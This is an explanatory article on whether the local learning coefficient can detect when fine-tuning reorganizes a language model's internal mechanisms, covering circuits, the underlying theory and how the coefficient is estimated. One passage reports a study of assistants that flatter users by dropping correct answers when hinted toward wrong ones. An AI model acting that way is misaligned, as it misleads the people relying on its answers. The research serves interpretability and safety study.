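# The local learning coefficient as a detector of reorganization during fine-tuning

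## What would it mean to detect reorganization during fine-tuning?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a trained neural network's performance constrains its parameters. Researchers have used it to identify stages in the initial training of small language models. After initial training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on narrower data. Fine-tuning can reorganize the model's internal mechanisms, or it can leave them in place and change only how strongly each one acts. It is an open question whether the LLC can detect such a reorganization and show when it happened.

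### Models and their parts

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts step by step. *Pretraining* uses a very large, general body of text. Pythia-1B, a research model with about a billion parameters, was pretrained on a collection that includes source code as well as prose. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Goat-7B, for example, is the general model Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. The *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. If a model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is about 0.69, and if it gave nine tenths, the loss is about 0.11. Training lowers the average loss, and the *loss curve* plots that average against training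 steps. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one step. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. *Attention heads* do part of this updating by carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end of "Mary smiled when John thanked", for instance, a head might draw mostly on "Mary". An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

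Heads work together in *circuits*, sets of components that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the 26 heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name.

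The main tool for establishing such things is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see how much the predictions depend on it. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its average over sentences about other people shrinks the preference for "Mary". But ablating one component at a time can understate what it does. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small copy the name only once the ordinary name movers are ablated, and these backup heads partly make up for the loss.

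### Reweighting and reorganization

Fine-tuning always changes parameters, and those changes can amount to reweighting or reorganization. *Reweighting* changes how strongly existing mechanisms act but leaves the mechanisms intact. *Reorganization* changes which components carry out a computation, or which algorithm they use.

Suppose a model completes notes about house sales, such as "Seller Lindqvist met buyer Okafor. The keys came from". After pretraining, it copies whichever name appeared last, so it answers Okafor when the right answer is Lindqvist. A company then fine-tunes it on 20,000 notes that mention buyer and seller in either order, and by the end it names the seller every time.

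If this was reweighting, the pretrained model already had strong heads that copy the last name and weak heads that copy the name next to the word "seller". Fine-tuning would then have strengthened the weak heads and weakened the strong ones. Ablations at the first and last checkpoints would show the same heads doing the same jobs, and only the sizes of the effects would differ.

In the case of reorganization, the pretrained model has no working way to use roles. During fine-tuning, a head in an early layer begins to attach the role to each name, and the late heads that used to pick out the name that came last begin to pick out the name with "seller" attached. Ablating the early head would do nothing at the first checkpoint but ruin the answers at the last. Accuracy and loss might not distinguish the two cases, since both could reach equal accuracy with a loss curve that slopes gently down.

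Most of the evidence from real models favours reweighting. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 72 heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The fine-tuned Goat-7B was 82% accurate on the task, against Llama's 66%. With every head outside the original circuit ablated, Goat-7B still reached 73%, and each group of heads kept its role. More recently, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. In multiple-choice tests, they traced this behaviour largely to a few heads that exist before any fine-tuning. When they copied the pretrained query and output weights of those heads (which govern where a head attends and what it writes) into the finished assistants, the assistants abandoned correct answers about as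 often as before. Later training seems to have changed when and how strongly the models use the circuit, though the circuit plays only a modest part outside multiple choice.

The contrary evidence comes from harder tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had picked tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and similar problems that it initially did poorly on, and traced circuits before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. The components mostly stayed, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. This is closer to reorganization but doesn't prove it, because their method includes only the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores. A connection that merely grew stronger can enter the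 top 5% and count as new.

The boundary between reweighting and reorganization is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task itself. Existing heads grew stronger, which is reweighting. But after three passes through the data, one of the backup heads was also working as a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 in the model's raw output scores. Chhabra and colleagues call this "amplification", since the algorithm stayed the same. Under the definition used here it is a small reorganization, because a new component now carries part of the computation. The extra heads in Goat-7B raise the same difficulty. When Prakash and colleagues traced its circuit afresh, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus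 about a hundred more. So a claim to have detected reorganization has to specify whether a change in one head's function is enough or the algorithm itself must change.

### What a smooth loss curve can hide

The loss curve is a poor place to look for sudden changes because it averages over many predictions. If one group of examples improves abruptly at step 300, another at step 450 and dozens more at other times, the average can still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) demonstrated this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, the groups corresponded to which digit the model was predicting. A further skill, carrying a digit, appeared only when they also split each example's loss by direction of movement in parameter space. *Sudden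 Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, whose accuracy on types of phrases jumped while the overall loss looked smooth.

Both results concern training from scratch. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning in five model architectures. After about four passes through the data, the correct token climbed from rank 99 to the top of a list of candidates within several more passes, while the loss showed no kink. At a quarter of the learning rate, the jump did not occur within ten passes. The ranking uses a score borrowed from quantum physics and describes competition between possible outputs rather than the components that produce them. The jump is therefore evidence of an event hidden from the loss, but not yet of a reorganization. Reweighting alone could produce it, because a head that strengthens gradually will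 at some point outweigh a competing head, and the answers then flip within a few steps although nothing inside the model is new.

### Why the date matters

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can settle whether a reorganization happened. It can't settle when, and several practical questions turn on that.

One is how much training the change needs. Suppose the house-sales model reorganized at step 600 of 2,000, after seeing 6,000 notes at ten new notes per step. A company with only 1,000 notes would have reason to worry that its model will go on copying the last name. Further runs could separate the amount of data from the length of training. If a run that cycles through 3,000 notes still reorganizes at step 600, the number of steps probably matters more than the number of distinct notes. In real cases, the change can take surprisingly little data. Gupta and colleagues found that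 about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, were enough to make a pretrained Llama model give in to hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Comparing the released checkpoints from before and after that larger training stage could not have shown how early the change can come.

Knowing when a reorganization happened also narrows the search for what changed. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers still assemble circuit accounts largely by hand, one task and one checkpoint at a time. That is impractical for 200 checkpoints of a routine fine-tuning run but manageable for the five around step 600. Intervention may also matter most at those checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noisy data or a change of optimizer during an abrupt transition did lasting damage to performance. Timing can rule out causal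 explanations as well, because a new behaviour should not appear well before the mechanism that supposedly produces it. Olsson and colleagues argue that abrupt changes inside a model matter for safety too, because they mean that undesired behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

### Four tests for a detector

A detector here is any quantity that one can compute at each checkpoint and plot against training steps. It must pass four tests to show when a reorganization happened.

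1. It moves when a mechanism changes. In the house-sales case, the curve should show something when the model starts to use roles, even if the loss does not.
2. It stays still when no mechanism changes. The hard case is reweighting, where the parameters, the loss and the answers all change but the mechanisms do not. If most fine-tuning is reweighting, as the studies above suggest, even a modest rate of false alarms would make most alarms false.
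3. It moves at the right step. A signal at step 1,500 for a change at step 600 would send researchers to the wrong checkpoints. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise any date can be.
4. It gives the same answer across seeds and settings. A seed fixes the random choices in a computation, such as the order of the training data, and settings are the choices an analyst makes when measuring.

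Each of the familiar measures has limitations as a detector of reorganization. The loss curve may not show the change at all, and the parameters' distance from their starting point grows under reweighting as well as reorganization. Ablation works better, but it requires knowing beforehand which components to ablate and on which task, and backup heads can mask the result. Ablation is more useful as a reference for checking a detector, because the first three tests all require an independent record of what changed and when. We already have that record in the invented case, but in a real model someone has to build it by intervening at many checkpoints.

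Two training runs can differ for good reasons, so a detector's results need not agree across seeds. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their seed. In one run a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, in another it took five, and the accuracies were 99% and 97%. Identical curves for those two runs would not be a reason to trust a detector more. Repeated measurements of the *same* checkpoints should agree when only the measurement's random draws or settings vary. Across training runs, the signal should follow whatever change each run actually underwent.

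The LLC is a candidate because it needs no prior guess about the mechanism. It comes from developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by looking at how it forms during training. Timaeus, a research organization that started in 2023, works on this mainly with tools from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same function. Roughly, the LLC is low when there are many ways to vary a model's parameters without harming its predictions, and high when there are few. A new mechanism should change how much the parameters can vary, so the LLC could shift even while the average loss changes smoothly. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the training of a transformer with three million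 parameters. Most of the stages it marked coincided with identifiable changes, including the formation of induction heads. They expect only large changes to show up, and someone must still work out what each one was. Daniel Murfet, who took part in that work, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that it remained unclear whether very large models also develop in distinct phases.

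## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The LLC describes the shape of the loss around one setting of a model's parameters. It doesn't directly measure heads or circuits, so its use as a detector depends on how that shape relates to what happens inside the model.

### The loss landscape

If a model has only two parameters, each pair of values gives some average loss, and we can draw that loss as the height of a surface above a flat map. This surface is the *loss landscape*, and training moves the parameters downhill on it. A real network's map has one dimension for each parameter.

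The loss landscape is *degenerate* at the bottom of a valley if some small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. Neural networks are highly degenerate because many different parameter settings compute the same function. For example, if a head writes a signal that no later layer uses, the weights that produce the signal can take any value without affecting the predictions. In algebraic terms, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

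### Counting nearby parameters that work

The LLC measures degeneracy through volume. In a small ball around a minimum of the loss, some parameters have a loss within ε of the minimum. V(ε) is the volume of this set of parameters, and the LLC is the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

A lower LLC means there is more room to vary the parameters while keeping the loss near its minimum. Suppose a model has a single parameter x and its loss is x². The loss stays within ε of its minimum when x is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The length is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and 0.02 when ε is 0.0001. It is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4), which falls only from 0.63 to 0.2 over the same range of ε, and the LLC is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on x at all, the length does not shrink as ε decreases, and the LLC is 0.

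When parameters enter the loss as separate terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. The LLC of x² + y² is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and with d parameters that each contribute a squared term it is d/2. The LLC is also d/2 for every *regular* model, one in which different parameter values always give different predictions and the Fisher information (how fast predictions change as the parameters move in each direction) is never zero in any direction. Models that fail either condition are *singular*, and Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists neural networks among them. In a singular model, the LLC is at most d/2 and can differ from one minimum to another.

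Networks also multiply parameters, since a signal passes through one layer's weights and then the next's. The smallest case has one weight per layer, x and y, and outputs xy times its input. If the right output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to x²y². The loss is then zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. To find the volume, keep both weights between −1 and 1 and write s for √ε. The loss is within ε when the product of x and y, ignoring signs, is at most s. The four quarters of the square are alike, so it is enough to work out the one where both weights are positive:

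1. For x between 0 and s, every y up to 1 qualifies. This strip has area s.
2. For x between s and 1, y can go up to s/x. The area is the integral of s/x from s to 1, which is s · log(1/s).
3. Adding the two and multiplying by four gives V(ε) = 4s(1 + log(1/s)) = √ε · (4 + 2 log(1/ε)).

The factor √ε makes the LLC 1/2, even though there are two parameters. The logarithm adds volume but grows too slowly to change the exponent. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume is 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for x² + y².

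Watanabe proved that the volume always takes this kind of form, under some technical conditions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, applied it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is the *multiplicity*, which sets the power of the logarithm. The multiplicity is 2 for x²y² and 1 for the earlier examples. For a product of even powers, each factor gives a candidate exponent, the reciprocal of its power, and the LLC is the smallest candidate. For x⁴y², the candidates are 1/4 and 1/2, so the LLC is 1/4. The multiplicity is the number of factors that have that smallest value.

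A network's loss is rarely such a simple product, but a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of coordinates turns it into one near any minimum, provided the loss is smooth enough. Finding those coordinates is very hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gave the first algorithm that finds the exact LLC for any polynomial in two parameters. For models with millions of parameters, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling.

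The LLC depends on the data as well as the parameters, because the data determine the loss. Its definition also requires the parameters to be at a minimum of the loss. At a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, the volume of parameters with a loss below the tolerance does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does. Levine lists finding the right replacement for the definition at such points as an open problem. Most checkpoints in the middle of training are not minima, so the theory does not strictly cover them.

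### Why curvature is not enough

The *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is a more familiar way to describe the bottom of a valley. Its trace adds up the curvature in all directions, and its rank counts the independent directions with nonzero curvature. Neither can replace the LLC, as these two-parameter examples show.

| Loss near the minimum | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC | Multiplicity |
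|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100x² + 100y² | 400 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two losses differ a hundredfold in trace but have the same LLC. The steeper valley contains less volume at every tolerance, but the volume of both valleys shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance decreases. This is why Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a valley. The last four losses all have a Hessian of zero, so the Hessian cannot distinguish a parameter that matters slightly from one that does not matter at all. In a small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on regression problems, LLC estimates showed clear stage boundaries, but Hessian statistics did not.

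The LLC's insensitivity to curvature makes it attractive as a detector of reorganization, because ideally it would change when fine-tuning reorganizes a model but not when it only reweights existing parts. In the house-sales model, with the data held fixed, making an existing head act twice as strongly may make the loss curve more steeply in that head's weights, but a weight that contributed 1/2 to the LLC still contributes 1/2. If the late heads instead begin to use a signal they didn't use before, the weights behind that signal start contributing to the LLC, which can then rise.

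The exact LLC doesn't depend on curvature because it is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, but any practical estimate is made at a finite distance from the checkpoint, where curvature can matter. Two different mechanisms can also have the same LLC, just as the functions x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y² do, so a model can reorganize without its LLC changing.

### Why it counts as complexity

Lau and colleagues present the LLC as a measure of complexity because it reflects how much information it takes to specify the parameters. Suppose we want to describe a trained model's parameters precisely enough to keep the loss within ε of the minimum. The smaller the region of acceptable parameters, the more bits the description needs. When the multiplicity is 1 and ε is already small, halving ε adds about λ bits, where λ is the LLC. That is 500 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters, but only 80 for a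 singular model of the same size with an LLC of 80. Twice the LLC therefore works as an effective number of parameters.

This count doesn't depend on how one parameterizes the network. In many networks, one can multiply all the weights into a unit by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten without changing any output. This rescaling changes the Hessian but not the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

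However, the LLC measures complexity relative to the model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model whose single parameter w, between 0 and 1, blends the identity function, which returns its input, with a random lookup table. The identity has weight w⁸ and the lookup table has weight 1 − w⁸. Most people would call the lookup table more complex, but its LLC is lower, at 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the identity. This is because w⁸ barely changes as w moves near 0, where the model is the lookup table, so a wide range of w values gives nearly the same function. Lau and colleagues use the example to respond to a critic, Skalse, who had objected that it is circular to explain networks' preference for simple functions by a preference for low LLC. They agree that the explanation would be circular on its own, but suspect that in real networks the LLC comes closer to complexity in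 the everyday sense.

Experiments on a small arithmetic task give some support to that suspicion. *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes networks trained to add numbers on a clock face with p hours. The LLC estimate grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned the general rule and roughly with p squared in networks that had only memorized answers, so the two kinds of solution have clearly different LLCs, at least in this task.

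### How a Bayesian learner jumps

Watanabe's theory explains why the LLC might change in steps during learning, but it is about Bayesian learning, not the way networks are usually trained. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters instead of settling on one. It starts with probabilities called the *prior*, then raises or lowers each setting's probability according to how well that setting predicts the data. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

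To compare two regions of parameters, one can compare their *free energy*, the negative logarithm of the probability mass that each has gathered (before rescaling so that the total is 1). The region with the lower free energy has more of the posterior. For the region around a minimum with average loss L, after n examples, Watanabe's formula is approximately:

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

The first term is the total loss over the data. Each new example adds about L to it, so the disadvantage of a less accurate solution grows in proportion to the number of examples.

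The second term accounts for how precisely the parameters must be set, and it follows from the volume law. After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n has a total excess loss well above one, so it has little probability. The remaining settings occupy roughly the volume at a tolerance of 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

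In a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models. λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. If the model can represent the source of the data exactly, the learner's expected loss is about λ/n higher than it would be with perfect knowledge of the source. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory, traces the name "learning coefficient" to these effects on learning.

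Jumps are possible because the two terms grow at different speeds. Suppose a small model predicts whether it will rain in the next hour. Its simple solution uses only the season and the time of day, and has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10. Its complex solution also uses air pressure, and has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 30. If these are the only two options, the formula gives the following.

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Posterior on complex |
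|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 687 | almost none |
| 9,000 | 4,591 | 4,593 | 11% |
| 9,500 | 4,842 | 4,835 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,076 | practically all |

With little data, the extra precision the complex solution requires outweighs its small gain in accuracy. With enough data, the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra precision, and the switch is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy. A free energy gap of 2 makes one solution about seven times as probable as the other, and a gap of 7 makes it about a thousand times as probable. Between 9,000 and 9,500 examples, the relative probability of the two solutions changed, but the solutions themselves did not.

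In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this prediction on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two, representing each input as an arrow in a plane, and then reconstructs them. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In a better one, all six point to the corners of a hexagon. The pentagon's LLC is 7 and the hexagon's is 8.5, because the hexagon fixes three more parameters and each adds 1/2. The theory predicted that the posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, the change came between 600 and 700 examples.

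### From sample size to training steps

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of the parameters slightly at each step. It cannot jump to a distant region just because the free energy there is lower. Also, n in the formula counts examples, while a training curve counts steps, which may revisit the same examples many times. Treating later training steps as larger samples is therefore an analogy. Hoogland and colleagues also call it an analogy, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link as conjectural. Levine treats a bridge between the two kinds of learning as an open problem.

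The most direct support comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments on the same small network. When they trained it by gradient descent, the loss levelled off at solutions of the same polygonal family, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the LLC estimate. They proposed that every such transition has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. But they never saw gradient descent jump from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest transition in the Bayesian case, and they concluded that neither kind of transition necessarily implies the other.

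A calculation in Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, also suggests that adding random noise to gradient descent pulls parameters that already have zero loss towards regions of lower LLC. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero along both axes. The LLC is 1/4 on the line x = 0, including the origin, and 1/2 on the rest of the line y = 0. The calculation suggests that parameters starting on the line y = 0 drift along it until they reach the origin, then stay on the line x = 0 for good. The result assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which ordinary training doesn't have, and Larsson did not prove that the process converges to the predicted motion.

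Lau and colleagues found a compatible pattern in an image classifier. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, both of which make training noisier, led to lower LLC estimates, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

Both results concern a preference for simplicity among solutions with equal loss. They don't explain the other half of the Bayesian account, the move to a more complex solution because it is more accurate. The evidence for that half comes mainly from the small network of Chen and colleagues and the experiments that track LLC estimates through training. In the two-term formula, more data can shift the preference to a new solution only if that solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC, since a solution with lower values of both would have been preferred from the start. But the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied also went through stages in which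 the LLC estimate fell, which doesn't match this pattern. Terms that the formula leaves out might account for this, or the analogy might not hold for those stages.

Researchers can use the LLC without settling whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, however the checkpoint was produced, so the LLC estimate describes the landscape around that checkpoint. Researchers still need the analogy between gradient descent and Bayesian learning to claim that a change in the estimate from one checkpoint to the next marks a move between distinct solutions.

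## How is it estimated in a trained network?

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near a checkpoint and averaging how much their loss exceeds the checkpoint's. A smaller average difference gives a lower estimate.

### The estimator

The LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of examples and β is the *inverse temperature*, which sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. The samples come from a distribution in which a parameter setting w has probability proportional to

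exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

where L(w) is the average loss over the n examples and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint w*. The first term makes settings with a high loss improbable. The second acts as a tether that makes distant settings improbable, and γ, the *localization strength*, sets how tight the tether is.

The formula multiplies by nβ because a larger nβ lowers the average loss of the samples, and the multiplication cancels that effect. For the one-parameter loss x² without the tether, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the LLC of x². For x⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4, which is also the correct LLC.

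Lau and colleagues derived the estimator from the free energy formula, F ≈ n · L + λ · log n. Solving this for λ requires F, which depends on an integral over every parameter setting in the region. Watanabe had shown that when β is 1/log n, the average of n · L over the samples matches F in its leading terms. Substituting this average for F avoids the integral, and solving for λ then gives the estimator above.

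The multiplier nβ is large in practice. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

### The sampling loop

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise and a pull back to the starting point. It begins at the checkpoint and repeats these steps:

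1. Pick a random mini-batch (a small subset of the examples) and compute its loss and gradient at the current parameters.
2. Record the loss.
3. Move the parameters slightly downhill, with the gradient multiplied by nβ.
4. Pull them back towards the checkpoint, in proportion to γ and to how far they have strayed.
5. Add a small random number to every parameter.

In symbols, one update changes the parameters by

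(ε/2) · ( −nβ · gradient + γ · (w* − w) ) + random noise with variance ε

where ε is the *step size*. In a direction where the loss rises steeply, the gradient soon pushes the parameters back. In a flat direction, the noise carries them outward until the tether holds them. After the last step, the analyst discards the early losses, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint and multiplies by nβ.

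Each SGLD step uses only a mini-batch, so it takes about as much compute as a training step. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a more careful sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), on a network small enough to make MALA practical. MALA uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. The two samplers gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

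### Choosing the settings

| Setting | If too low | If too high | Values Lau and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Samples spread too slowly, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or crash the run | 0.00000002 to 0.001 |
| Inverse temperature β | Samples reach parameters with a much higher loss | The sampler needs smaller steps, and so more of them | 1/log n |
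| Localization strength γ | Samples can wander off to a region of lower loss | The tether drowns out the landscape | 1 to 100 |
| Batch size | Gradients and recorded losses are noisy | Each step costs more | 32 to 2,048 |
| Burn-in (discarded early steps) | The estimate includes the initial climb and is too low | Few samples remain | 90% of steps in the main experiments |
| Number of chains (separate runs from one checkpoint) | Random error is large and hard to judge | Cost grows | up to 20 |

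In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. They tune it by computing the probability that MALA would have accepted each SGLD step, aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps should be smaller, and a higher one means larger steps would save time. Their written advice reverses these corrections, which must be a slip, since smaller steps raise the acceptance probability. Larger models tend to need smaller steps. For networks of about a thousand parameters, they took 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷, and for networks of 100 million parameters, they took 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸.

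The recorded losses show how much burn-in to discard. They start near the checkpoint's loss, climb as the samples spread out, and level off once the samples have settled. Lau and colleagues warn that the losses should be flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low.

To plot the estimate over training, they tune the settings once and keep them for every checkpoint, so that a change in the estimate can't come from a change in the settings. However, the settings will suit some checkpoints badly. In their image classifier, ResNet18, a few runs diverged or gave negative estimates, and they removed those runs by hand.

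Estimating the coefficient at many points during training also takes a lot of compute. In one ResNet18 experiment, it was estimated after every 1,000 training steps, and each estimate took 3,000 sampling steps with batches four times as large as those used in training. The sampling therefore processed twelve times as many images as the training did.

### What the estimate equals for a quadratic loss

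A quadratic loss is simple enough to work out exactly what the estimator returns, including the effect of the tether. Let x be the distance from the checkpoint in some direction and μ the curvature in that direction, so that the loss rises by ½μx². The total rise is the sum over all directions. Then:

1. The probability of x is proportional to exp(−½(aμ + γ)x²), a bell curve with variance 1/(aμ + γ).
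2. The average of ½μx² is therefore ½ · μ/(aμ + γ).
3. Multiplying by a and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ · Σ aμ/(aμ + γ)

Suppose that a is 100, γ is 1, and a model has three parameters with curvatures 10, 0.01 and 0.

| Curvature μ | aμ/(aμ + γ) | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
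| Total | | about 0.75 | 1 |

Unlike the exact LLC, the estimate counts a direction fully only if its curvature is well above γ/a, which is 0.01 here. It hardly counts directions with curvature far below that.

This weakens one of the LLC's main attractions as a detector, its insensitivity to curvature. If fine-tuning strengthens an existing head and the curvature in one direction rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the LLC stays the same, but that direction's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A fourfold increase from 10 to 40 would add less than 0.001. So reweighting can change the estimate, by an amount that depends on how many directions have curvatures near γ/a.

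A larger a brings the estimate closer to the LLC. At a = 10,000, the direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.495. But the estimate can converge very slowly when the minimum is more degenerate than a quadratic one. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of x²y², whose LLC is 1/2. With γ at 0.25, an ideal sampler would return about 0.43 at a = 10,000. By the same formula, raising a to 100 million would bring it only to about 0.46.

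Rescaling a network's weights also makes the LLC harder to estimate, although its exact value doesn't change. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and got a constant estimate, but they had to set separate step sizes for the layers by hand because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

We have so far assumed that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss. In the middle of training it usually isn't, so the samples can have a lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, although the LLC itself never is.

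The simplest example is a loss that changes at a constant rate g in one direction and has no curvature. The samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/γ, but its centre is no longer the checkpoint. It lies a distance ag/γ downhill, where the tether balances the slope. The average loss there is ag²/γ lower than at the checkpoint, so the estimate is

λ̂ = −a²g²/γ

With a = 100, γ = 1 and a slope of 0.01, this is −1. If the flat direction in the three-parameter example had that slope, the total estimate would drop from 0.75 to −0.25.

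A change in the slope alone can also create a trend in the estimate. If the slope halves to 0.005 as training settles, its contribution shrinks from −1 to −0.25 and the estimate rises by 0.75. On a plot, this would look like growing complexity, although the curvatures haven't changed.

The effect can be very large in a real network. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and averaged their estimates at each checkpoint. The average was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one *epoch*, or pass through the data, and did not become positive until the ninth epoch.

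Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint when samples escape to a lower loss. These changes keep the samples closer to the checkpoint, so the samples also provide less information about the landscape. One can instead subtract a different reference loss, such as the lowest loss found during sampling or the lowest loss found by sampling around the final checkpoint. Cai tried both on the MNIST networks. Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate rose by 121, but the estimate fell by 26 with the first alternative and by 412 with the second. All three estimates used the same samples, so they moved in different directions only because their reference losses differed.

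### Using the variance instead

Toru Imai proposed a way to avoid the reference loss in 2019. It estimates the LLC from how much the loss varies among the samples:

λ̂ = a² · variance of the loss

For the loss x², the variance without a tether is 1/(2a²), which again gives an estimate of 1/2. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this method doesn't require a reference loss.

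The slope still affects the variance-based estimate. In the constant-slope example, the estimate is +a²g²/γ, the same size as the error in the standard estimate but with the opposite sign. In the three-parameter example, the estimate would be about 0.62 without the slope and 1.62 with it. The problem is harder to notice because a variance-based estimate can't be negative.

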